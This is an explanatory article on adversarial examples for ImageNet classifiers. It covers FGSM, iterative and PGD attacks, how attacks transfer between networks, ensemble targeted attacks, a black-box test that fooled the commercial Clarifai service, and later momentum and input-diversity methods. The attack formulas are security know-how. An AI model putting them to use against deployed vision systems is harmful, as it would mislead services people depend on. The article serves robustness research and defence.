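# Adversarial examples at ImageNet scale: transfer between classifiers, adversarial training and label leaking

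## Adversarial images and the attacks that make them

An adversarial example is an image with a small, calculated alteration meant to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. A classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed set of classes, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights fitted to labelled photographs. The alteration, or perturbation, is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example even if the classifier still gives the right answer.

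Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, were the first to train a large classifier of everyday photographs on adversarial images, and researchers have continued to study three of their findings. Perturbations computed on one network often fool another. Training on adversarial images makes a network resist some attacks but not others. A network can also learn to infer the correct label from the perturbation itself, which makes it look more robust than it is. How far each finding holds depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation.

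### ImageNet and its accuracy measures

The photographs come from ImageNet, which held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts by August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Most work on classifiers uses the subset from the annual contest of that name, which has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. Each image has one correct label. Some classes are more specific than others, and 120 of them are dog breeds.

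The network gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability for every image. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class gets the highest probability, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct class is among the five highest. Random guessing would score 0.1% top-1 and 0.5% top-5. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet contest as 28.2% in 2010 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

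Most of the 2016 experiments used a network called Inception v3. Its designers reported error rates of 21.2% (top-1) and 5.6% (top-5) in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). The copy that Kurakin and colleagues trained had 78.4% top-1 and 94.0% top-5 accuracy on unaltered, or "clean", images. Its top-1 accuracy under attack should therefore be compared with about 78% rather than 100%.

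### Where the subject came from

The American standards institute NIST (2025) dates the earliest known attacks of this kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004 two groups showed that the linear classifiers in spam filters have adversarial examples. In 2013 two more groups independently found that an attacker could use gradients to construct adversarial examples for linear models and neural networks. One group worked mainly with simpler classifiers, while the other, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), attacked deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

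Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label l for an image x and looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the network classify the image as l, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. Because solving this exactly is hard, they instead minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) with L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimiser, and repeated the optimisation for different values of the constant c. They made AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest, classify as "ostrich" a variety of photographs that it had originally classified correctly. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

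They also compared their perturbations with random noise on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely legible, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Computed perturbations about one-sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero, which shows that the direction of a change matters much more than its size.

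Running a full optimisation for every image is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a formula that needs a single gradient, and used it to make GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Although attacks on ImageNet networks existed early, Kurakin and colleagues noted that all earlier work on defences had used small-image datasets like MNIST and CIFAR-10 (colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, made a similar point about research on whether attacks transfer between networks.

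The computation required was probably the main reason adversarial training wasn't applied to ImageNet sooner. Adversarial training needs new attacks at every training step, and Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that L-BFGS had made extensive experiments difficult. Their one-gradient formula removed that obstacle, but training an ImageNet network took a lot of computation even without attacks, and the 2016 runs used 50 machines.

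### The loss, the gradient and the limit ε

The attacks all work on the network's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For an image X and a class y it is

J(X, y) = −log p(y | X),

where p(y | X) is the probability the network gives to y. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. In training, an algorithm computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. The result, written ∇J, is the gradient with respect to the pixels: one number per pixel value, positive where brightening that value would raise the loss and negative where darkening it would. One backward pass through the network yields all of them.

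Something has to keep the picture recognisable. The usual rule is that no pixel value may move by more than ε. Mathematicians call the largest single change the L∞ norm of the perturbation, so this is an L∞ limit. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, a paper from a few months before their ImageNet training study, enforced it with a clipping step, which takes each value X′ of the altered image and replaces it with

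min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}.

With ε = 8, a pixel value of 250 may end up anywhere from 242 to 255.

Researchers report ε in different units. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a whole number such as ε = 16 means 16 of those levels. Those who rescale images to run from 0 to 1 write 16/255, about 0.063, and some write 16/256, which is 0.0625; the difference is too small to matter. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10. The 0.3 is far larger than the 8 because it is on the 0-to-1 scale, where it equals 76.5 levels. The panda's ε of 0.007 was one level after GoogLeNet's conversion of pixel values.

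Kurakin and colleagues took ε up to 16 on ImageNet because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they see them at all. Current practice is stricter. The public RobustBench leaderboards use 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). A few authors do not use ε. Liu and colleagues instead measured the root-mean-square change over all pixel values, and most of their ImageNet results are for images with a change of about 23. A root-mean-square change cannot exceed the largest single change, so those perturbations are bigger than any that ε = 16 allows.

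### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why small perturbations can fool classifiers. *A Survey of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives the input size of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, as 299 by 299 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. Suppose a crude classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds the products to get a score w·x, and answers "dog" if the score is high enough.

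An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can raise the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Each change then raises the score, and the total increase is ε times the sum of |w|. If all the weights have magnitude 0.0001 and ε = 1, the score rises by 26.8, although no value in the picture changes by more than one level.

If coin tosses choose the signs instead, each value still changes by one level, but the changes mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is ε times the weight size times √268,203, or about 0.05. The computed perturbation produces a shift √268,203, or about 518, times as large. To match it, random signs would have to change every value by about 518 levels, roughly twice the full range from black to white. This assumes weights of equal size; for weights drawn from a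 bell curve, the factor is about 413. The factor grows with image size, and for a 28×28 MNIST digit with equal weights it is only 28.

### Five attacks

**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, applies this reasoning to a network. Very close to the image X, the loss behaves like a linear score whose weights are the gradient, so the attacker takes the sign of the gradient and steps the full distance:

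X′ = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y)).

Here y is the true label, which the attacker must know. FGSM is a one-step attack: it computes one gradient and moves once.

Real networks are not linear over that distance. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is much less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues measured a top-1 error of about 63% to 69% for Inception v3 under FGSM across the whole range from ε = 2 to ε = 32. If the loss kept rising in a straight line, a step sixteen times as long should have done much more damage. The linear account explains well why a tiny step can fool a network, but it predicts the effect of larger steps poorly.

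**Step l.l.** (one step towards the least likely class) leaves the true label out. The attacker runs the network on the clean image, notes the class ℓ with the lowest probability, and moves so as to lower the loss for that class:

X′ = X − ε · sign(∇J(X, ℓ)).

The minus sign makes the attack push the image towards a chosen wrong class instead of away from the right one. In their earlier paper, Kurakin and colleagues chose the least likely class as the target because ImageNet has many similar classes. An attack that only pushes away from the right class may just swap one breed of sled dog for another. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Siberian husky and an Alaskan malamute, a confusion that is easy to cause and fairly harmless. The least likely class for a dog would more probably be something like an aeroplane.

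**The basic iterative method** breaks the FGSM step into small ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

X₀ = X, Xₖ₊₁ = Clip(Xₖ + α · sign(∇J(Xₖ, y))).

Clip is the operation given above, α is the step size, and y is again the true label. Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1 and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. A pixel value needs at least ε steps of size 1 to reach the edge of its allowed range, and the extra steps allow for a gradient that changes sign. With 10 steps at ε = 8, a value can take one step backwards and still finish at the edge. They chose this heuristic so that values could reach the edge without too much computation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) states the general condition that, with k steps, the step size should be at least ε/k.

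**The iterative least-likely method** does the same for step l.l.:

X₀ = X, Xₖ₊₁ = Clip(Xₖ − α · sign(∇J(Xₖ, ℓ))).

The attacker fixes ℓ once, from the clean image, and uses the same α and number of steps. The true label plays no part.

**PGD**, projected gradient descent, is the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard:

Xₖ₊₁ = Π(Xₖ + α · sign(∇J(Xₖ, y))).

Π stands for projection, which moves an image to the nearest permitted one. Under an L∞ limit, this is the same as clipping. PGD in its usual form also uses the true label. It differs from the basic iterative method in its starting point, which Mądry and colleagues drew at random from all the images within ε of the original. An attacker can then restart from many points and keep the best result. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 and tested with up to 20.

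"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" justifies its trust in PGD with an experiment on a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. From 100,000 random starts per image, the attack ended at many different points, but the final losses clustered tightly, with none far above the rest. The paper conjectures that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment is good evidence for small images, but the paper does not repeat it on ImageNet.

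These accuracies from the 2016 paper, for a normally trained Inception v3 at ε = 16, show roughly how much the choice of attack matters. The FGSM row comes from a sample of 1,000 images and the other rows from the full validation set.

| Attack | Gradients computed | Label in the loss | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0 | – | 78.4% | 94.0% |
| FGSM | 1 | true | 35% | 54% |
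| Step l.l. | 1 | least likely | 29.5% | 57.2% |
| Basic iterative | 20 | true | 25.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative least-likely | 20 | least likely | 0.7% | 4.4% |

After twenty gradient steps towards the least likely class, the network classifies almost no images correctly. The basic iterative method fails on about a quarter of the images, but when it succeeds, it nearly always pushes the correct class out of the top five as well, which fits its only aim of making that class improbable. After a single step towards the least likely class, by contrast, the correct class often still ranks second or third.

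Increasing ε does not fix the weakness of the one-step attacks. In their earlier paper, Kurakin and colleagues raised ε as high as 128 on all 50,000 validation images. Accuracy under FGSM stayed roughly level until ε = 32 and then fell almost to zero, but by then the noise had made the images unrecognisable to people too.

### What the attacker knows

All five formulas use the gradient, which can't be computed without the network's weights. Whether an attacker has the weights is part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The value of ε limits the adversary's capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Step l.l. aims at a particular class, although Kurakin and colleagues counted any misclassification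 as a success.

A white-box attacker has the target network's parameters and can compute its gradients. NIST defines the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and any defences in place. Few real attackers know that much, but researchers still test mostly against white-box attacks because these are the strongest and so measure a defence most accurately, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out. White-box tests can also expose a defence that works only while its details stay secret.

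A black-box attacker doesn't know the model's parameters, but some can send images to the system and see its output. If the system returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how they change as the image changes. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary between two classes. NIST reports that recent methods of this sort typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

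The other black-box route needs no queries. The attacker computes the perturbation on their own network, the source model, and then tries the image on the target model. Liu and colleagues did this to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service. They knew neither its training data nor its type of network, and its labels were quite different from ImageNet's. Images they had computed on public ImageNet networks still fooled the service, and some pushed it towards the wrong answer they had chosen.

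## How often attacks transfer between ImageNet classifiers

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four networks they had trained separately on ImageNet. Networks A and B were both Inception v3 but started from different random weights and received the training images in different orders. Network C was an Inception v3 that used ELU instead of the usual ReLU as its activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. Network D was Inception v4, a larger successor.

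For each source model and attack, "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" took 1,000 random images, computed adversarial versions at ε = 16 and ran them through the source and target models. It kept only the images that the source classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack. The transfer rate is the share of those images whose adversarial versions the target also misclassified.

The transfer rate from network A to network B was 56% for FGSM, 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the iterative least-likely method. The order was the same across all twelve combinations of different networks, with rates of 47% to 59% for FGSM, 30% to 46% for the basic iterative method and 9% to 15% for the iterative least-likely method. Attacks usually transferred least often to Inception v4.

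The stronger an attack is against the source network, the less often it transfers. The iterative least-likely method is the strongest against the source and transfers worst. Kurakin and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that iterative attacks overfit: over the course of twenty gradient steps, the perturbation becomes fitted to details of one network's weights that another network does not share. They concluded that one-step attacks are the best choice for an attacker without access to the target.

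However, this comparison mixes the effect of taking more steps with the effect of changing the attack's goal. FGSM and the basic iterative method both push the image away from its true class, so the drop from 56% to 46% comes from taking many steps instead of one. Both iterative attacks take twenty steps, so the further drop to 13%, which is most of the gap between the best and worst attack, comes from aiming at the least likely class.

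Transfer also rises with ε, even when a larger ε barely increases how often the source is fooled. Between two Inception v3 networks, raising ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of images that fooled the source by less than 1%, but increased the number that also fooled the target by more than 20%. A transfer rate of 56% at ε = 16 would thus have been about 47% or lower at ε = 8.

### Transfer rate and raw error rate

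The transfer rate suits an attacker who can test every image on their own network first and send only the ones that work. An attacker who has to alter particular images can't discard the failures, so the relevant measure is the raw error rate, the share of all 1,000 altered images that the target gets wrong. The one-step attack stands out much less on this measure, which Kurakin and colleagues report in an appendix. The table gives both measures with A as the source and B as the target.

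| Attack | Top-1 error on A | Transfer rate to B | Top-1 error on B | Top-5 error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | about 22% | – | about 22% | about 6% |
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% | 28% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 46% | 51% | 17% |
| Iterative least-likely | 100% | 13% | 32% | 12% |

FGSM and the basic iterative method produce nearly the same top-1 error on B, because the iterative method fools A more often but a smaller share of its successes transfer. Network A misclassifies about 22 of every 100 clean images. If those stay wrong under attack, FGSM newly fools A on 65 − 22 = 43 images and the iterative method on 78 − 22 = 56. Multiplying by the transfer rates gives about 24 images that fool both networks with FGSM and 26 with the iterative method.

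The raw error rates also include B's ordinary mistakes, since B misclassifies about 22% of clean images. FGSM and the basic iterative method add about 30 points to that baseline. The iterative least-likely method adds only 10, so most of its 32% error rate comes from mistakes B makes anyway.

The transfer rate has a milder form of the same problem. The filter requires the source, but not the target, to have classified the clean image correctly, so some of the 13% must be images that B would have got wrong without any attack.

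Later studies mostly avoid this by starting from images that every tested network classifies correctly. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) used 1,000 such images at ε = 16. FGSM examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of images, and examples from a ten-step iterative attack did so on 22.8%. Kurakin and colleagues had reported transfer rates from A to D of 47% for FGSM and 33% for the iterative attack, with raw error rates of 45% and 42%.

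The two sets of results differ less than they appear to. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) lists the clean accuracy of Inception v4 as 80.2%. Subtracting the 19.8% of clean images it misclassifies from the raw rates leaves about 25 and 22 percentage points, or 31% and 28% of the clean images it classifies correctly. A "47% transfer rate" and a "28% success rate" can therefore come from much the same attack on the same kinds of network.

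FGSM and the basic iterative method nearly tie only on top-1 error. FGSM pushes the correct class out of B's top five guesses on 28% of images, compared with 17% for the basic iterative method and about 6% with no attack. On the source network, the iterative method does this on 76% of images, but very little of that additional effect transfers to B. Measured by top-5 error, which is stricter, the 2016 claim that one-step attacks transfer better holds up well within this set of networks.

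### What 1,000 images can show

An error rate of 52% measured on 1,000 random images has a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1000), or 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about three points either way. The margin for the difference between two such rates from separate samples is about 4.4 points, so a result of 52% against 51% does not show which attack is better.

The ten-point gap in transfer rate is more reliable, although the filter leaves fewer images. With roughly 430 successful FGSM images and 560 iterative ones, the margin of error on the difference is about six points. FGSM also produces higher raw top-1 error in all twelve combinations of source and target, by 1 to 10 points. These comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same networks, but they do suggest that FGSM has a small real advantage.

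How often an attack transfers can depend heavily on which images are used. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) attacked 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks all classified correctly. Transfer success differed by up to 12.5% between random draws of 1,000 images, though two ordinary draws would differ by much less. About half of the images were fragile, meaning that plain noise or a change of contrast made at least one network misclassify them. A sample with many fragile images will make any attack appear to transfer well, so it is better to compare attacks on the same images.

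### Liu and colleagues: five networks and larger perturbations

In the same year, Liu and colleagues ran a transfer experiment with more varied networks and far fewer images. They used three ResNets (with 50, 101 and 152 layers), VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and picked 100 validation images that all five classified correctly. They scored each attack by the target network's accuracy on the adversarial images, so lower accuracy means better transfer.

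Their main attack optimised the pixel values, running Adam, a standard algorithm for training networks, for 100 iterations to make the true class improbable. They set no explicit limit on the perturbation and controlled its size through Adam's learning rate. They also tried two one-step attacks, FGSM, which moves every pixel value by the same amount, and the "fast gradient" method, which moves each value in proportion to its gradient. The root-mean-square change was about 23 for all three attacks.

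The table shows the target's remaining top-1 accuracy, first for the optimisation attack and then for the fast gradient method.

| Source | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0% / 4% | 13% / 13% | 18% / 13% | 19% / 20% | 11% / 12% |
| ResNet-101 | 19% / 19% | 0% / 4% | 21% / 11% | 21% / 23% | 12% / 13% |
| ResNet-50 | 23% / 25% | 20% / 19% | 0% / 5% | 21% / 25% | 18% / 14% |
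| VGG-16 | 22% / 20% | 17% / 16% | 17% / 15% | 0% / 1% | 5% / 7% |
| GoogLeNet | 39% / 25% | 38% / 25% | 34% / 17% | 19% / 19% | 0% / 1% |

Averaged over the twenty pairs of different networks, the targets kept 20.4% accuracy under the optimisation attack and 17.6% under the fast gradient method, so about four in five images transferred. Similar design didn't always make transfer more likely. Images computed on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than images computed on the two other ResNets did.

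FGSM transferred worst, leaving 26.5% accuracy on average. It transferred less well than the fast gradient method in nineteen of the twenty pairs and tied in the other. With 100 images, the margin of error on a single accuracy of 20% is about eight points, so most differences between individual pairs in the table could be due to chance. FGSM's weaker transfer is less likely to be, because it is consistent across pairs.

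Large perturbations degrade images even when they aren't designed to cause errors. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding random Gaussian noise with a root-mean-square change of 23.6. ResNet-101 still classified 86% of the noisy images correctly, and GoogLeNet 67%. Noise therefore accounts for some of the errors, especially on GoogLeNet, but far fewer than four in five.

The computed perturbations also transferred much less often when they were smaller. With a much lower learning rate, the optimisation attack found perturbations with a root-mean-square change of only 1.2 to 1.6, about fifteen times smaller than before. These still fooled the source network on every image, but the other networks classified 84% to 100% of the perturbed images correctly.

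### Why the two studies rank the attacks differently

FGSM transferred most often of the attacks in Kurakin and colleagues' study and least often in Liu and colleagues'. Much of this difference probably comes from how each study measured the size of a perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues fixed the largest change to any pixel value, and under that limit FGSM is the best single step on a linear loss. Liu and colleagues held the root-mean-square change roughly equal, and under that constraint the best single step follows the gradient itself, with larger changes where the gradient is larger.

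Liu and colleagues' perturbations were also larger than ε = 16 allows. Their optimisation attack could change single pixels by much more than 16, whereas an iterative attack clips each change at that limit. When they made their attack find tiny perturbations, it always fooled the source model but the examples rarely transferred, as Kurakin and colleagues had described.

The scoring method also affects the comparison. Liu and colleagues counted every image, including those on which the attack failed against its own source model. This helps the optimisation attack, which never failed against its source, and hurts FGSM, which left the source with up to 13% accuracy. The transfer rate removes this advantage by excluding the failed images. Kurakin and colleagues also tested four closely related Inception models, and a ranking of attacks on those may not hold between a ResNet and VGG-16.

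Petrov and Hospedales (2019) point out in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that one attack may transfer better than another just because it changes the image more. To control for this, they ran each attack until it fooled the source classifier on nearly every image, then clipped the results to a common limit. They also rounded pixel values to whole numbers, because an attacker has to save the image in an ordinary file and rounding can undo a very small perturbation.

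### Are one-step attacks better for black-box use?

Later comparisons are divided. Su and colleagues tested 306 source–target pairs among 18 ImageNet networks, and their results agreed with the 2016 ranking. FGSM transferred at least as well as its iterative version, and attacks with fewer iterations transferred better. Dong and colleagues found that FGSM transferred better in ten of the twelve pairs among their four normally trained networks.

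*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) reports the opposite result. The experiment used 5,000 images that all the networks classified correctly and set ε = 15. The iterative attack transferred better than FGSM in 22 of 30 pairs of networks, often by a wide margin when the two networks were similar. The exceptions were the eight pairs with a VGG network as source and a ResNet or DenseNet as target. Wu, Zhu and colleagues concluded that which attack transfers better depends on how similar the two networks are.

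*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) again found that FGSM transferred more often than the plain iterative attack, in a benchmark with ResNet-50 as the source model. The table compares some of these results. Its last column gives the iterative attack's total step length (number of steps times step size) as a multiple of ε.

| Study | Source → target | FGSM | Iterative | Total step length ÷ ε |
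|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Inception v3 → Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 1.0 |
| Dong and colleagues | ResNet-152 → Inception v3 | 35.0% | 26.7% | 1.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 1.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 1.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | ResNet-18 → ResNet-101 | 36.9% | 43.4% | 1.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-161 | 38.5% | 73.6% | 1.7 |
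| Wu and colleagues | VGG-13 → DenseNet-121 | 19.1% | 15.9% | 1.7 |

The last column may explain part of the disagreement. When the steps add up to exactly ε, any change in a gradient's sign leaves that pixel value short of the edge of its range, so the iterative perturbation ends up smaller than the FGSM one at the same nominal ε. In Wu and colleagues' attack, the steps added up to more than ε, so a pixel value could still reach the edge after some reversals. Kurakin and colleagues' ratio of 1.25 lies in between, and so does their result, a near-tie in raw top-1 error. But the studies also used different networks, and FGSM transferred better from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 despite the iterative attack's longer steps, so step length can't fully explain the disagreement.

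The iterative attack is the clearer choice when an attacker has several source networks. Dong and colleagues computed attacks on three networks at once and tested them on a fourth, and the iterative attack beat FGSM on all four held-out networks. With Inception v3 held out, the iterative attack fooled it on 72.1% of images and FGSM on 45.7%. The same iterative attack had fooled Inception v3 on at most 37.8% of images when computed on a single other network. This fits the overfitting explanation, since a perturbation that must fool three networks can rely less on the peculiarities of one.

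Kurakin and colleagues' advice therefore holds only for simple attacks computed on one network, and only for some pairs of networks and some settings. It fails when the attacker combines several networks. Adding momentum to the iterative attack also makes it transfer more often than FGSM.

The source network can matter as much as the attack. Su and colleagues found that VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the best sources for every attack they tried, while images from most other networks transferred well only to networks in the same family. Petrov and Hospedales also found VGG networks to be better sources than Inception networks. Wu and colleagues got poor results from VGG sources, possibly because their versions included batch normalisation, an extra operation that rescales signals inside the network. Transfer between two networks is also often more successful in one direction than the other. In Wu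 and colleagues' tests, the iterative attack succeeded on 58.7% of images from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, but on 15.9% from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121.

Most of these figures come from convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) argue that testing only between such networks overestimates transfer, because the networks share design biases. The 2026 benchmark is consistent with this. FGSM images from ResNet-50 fooled three other convolutional networks at rates of 33% to 55%. The rates were only 12% to 19% for four vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them with one another.

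Transfer rates fall further when perturbations are smaller and when targets preprocess images as a deployed system would. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used ε = 8/255 and 5,000 images that all ten target networks classified correctly. A plain iterative attack from ResNet-50 reduced the targets' average accuracy only to 86.2%. When each target first resized and cropped the image in its usual way, average accuracy was 87.8%, so the attack transferred on about one image in eight.

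### Targeted attacks and ensembles

All the rates so far are for untargeted attacks, but Liu and colleagues also tested targeted ones. They chose a target label for each of the 100 images that was far in meaning from the true label. They then measured the matching rate, which is the share of adversarial images that a network classified as their target labels.

The optimisation attack had a matching rate of 100% on the source network but only 0% to 4% on the other networks. Raising the root-mean-square change from about 23 to 31 made almost no difference, and the highest rate on the other networks was 5%. The targeted fast gradient method seldom produced the chosen label even on its source network, because moving in a single direction from an image reaches only a few of the 1,000 classes.

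This result has held up on larger samples. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a team in a 2017 contest that ran ten-step targeted attacks on 1,000 images, using a single network to create each attack. The attacks lowered the accuracy of other networks, but those networks almost never gave the chosen label. Running more iterations doesn't help either. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports that the plain iterative attack had a targeted success rate of 0.1% from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 after 400 iterations, although more elaborate attacks reach about 20%.

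Liu and colleagues' solution was to attack several networks at once. They reasoned that an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool one more. For k networks that give the chosen label y* the probabilities p₁(y* | X′), …, pₖ(y* | X′), the attack minimises

−log(α₁p₁(y* | X′) + … + αₖpₖ(y* | X′)),

where the weights α add up to 1. They gave four networks equal weight, computed an Adam update for each, added the four updates to the image and repeated this 100 times. Then they tested the result on the fifth network, which had played no part.

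| Held-out network | Gave the chosen label | Chosen label among its top five |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 87% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 86% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 32% |

These rates are much higher than the earlier 0% to 5%, at a similar root-mean-square change of about 30. The ResNets were the easiest targets, but the ensemble used to attack each one included two other ResNets. The ensembles used against VGG-16 and GoogLeNet included no closely related network, so their rates of 24% and 11% better indicate how often attacks would transfer to an unfamiliar network.

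Untargeted attacks on the ensemble reduced the held-out networks' accuracy to between 0% and 6%, with a root-mean-square change of about 17, smaller than in the single-network tests. The ensemble improved targeted attacks only when they took many steps. When Liu and colleagues applied the one-step attacks to an ensemble, the chosen label transferred on no more than 1% of images.

### The test on Clarifai

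Liu and colleagues then submitted the 100 original images and 400 adversarial images to the commercial service Clarifai.com. They judged the service's labels for the originals correct. Half of the adversarial images were targeted and half untargeted. Within each half, 100 came from VGG-16 alone and 100 from an ensemble of every network except ResNet-152.

Most of the untargeted images fooled the service. It gave labels unrelated to the true content to 57% of the targeted images made with VGG-16 and 76% of those made with the ensemble. It gave labels close to the attacker's chosen one to 2% of the targeted VGG-16 images and 18% of the targeted ensemble images. One picture of a dog sled was altered so that the ImageNet networks would classify it as a rose hip, and the service labeled it "cherry", "branch" and "fruit".

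Liu and colleagues had to judge by eye whether a label was wrong or close to the target, because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's. The 57% and 76% also need some discounting, because image distortion alone could have caused some of the errors. The ensemble images had a root-mean-square change of about 30, and random noise of roughly that size (28) made GoogLeNet misclassify 45% of images. Noise is a much less likely explanation for the 18%, since it never produced the chosen label in their ImageNet tests.

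## How later attacks were made to transfer better

Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that iterative attacks transferred less often than one-step attacks. Within two years, researchers had developed iterative attacks that transferred more often than one-step attacks. Dong and colleagues did this first, roughly doubling the plain iterative attack's success on other networks by changing one line of its update rule.

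Dong and colleagues compared crafting a perturbation to training a classifier, with the source model as the training set and the target model as the test set. An attacker fits the perturbation to the source and hopes that it also works on the target, just as someone training a classifier hopes that it works on new images. On this view, the plain iterative attack overfits the source model. FGSM underfits it and often fails even on that model.

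Dong and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the number of steps from 1 to 10, with Inception v3 as the source and ε = 16. As the plain attack took more steps, it fooled the other networks less often, although by ten steps it fooled Inception v3 on every image.

People who train classifiers reduce overfitting by stabilising the optimiser, randomly altering the training images and collecting more data. Each of these methods has a counterpart in the later attacks.

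### Momentum

The plain attack follows whatever gradient it finds at each step. The momentum attack follows a running total of all the gradients so far:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇J(Xₖ, y) / ‖∇J(Xₖ, y)‖₁

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

The total g starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by ‖∇J‖₁, the sum of its absolute values, keeps steps with large gradients from dominating the total. The decay factor μ controls how quickly old gradients fade. Setting μ = 0 gives the plain iterative attack, while at μ = 1 every earlier gradient keeps its full weight. Dong and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 2 and found that transfer was best near 1.

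The momentum attack averages the gradients from the points it passes through, so a direction that raises the loss at many of them has more influence than one that raises it at only a single point. With ten steps at ε = 16, images made using Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the same attack without momentum. The momentum attack still fooled Inception v3 on every image.

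Some of the gain from momentum may come from larger perturbations. The ten steps add up to exactly ε, so a pixel value that reverses direction even once ends up short of its limit. Momentum makes reversals rarer, and Dong and colleagues noted that the larger overall perturbation might help. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, repeated the comparison with steps that added up to about 1.25 times ε, which leaves room for a few reversals. Momentum still more than doubled the average success rate, so larger perturbations probably don't explain the whole gain.

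### Random changes to the image

Xie and colleagues went on to borrow data augmentation, the practice of randomly resizing, cropping or rotating training photographs so that a network does not overfit to them. Their attack computes each gradient on a randomly altered copy of the current image:

Xₖ₊₁ = Clip(Xₖ + α · sign(∇J(T(Xₖ), y)))

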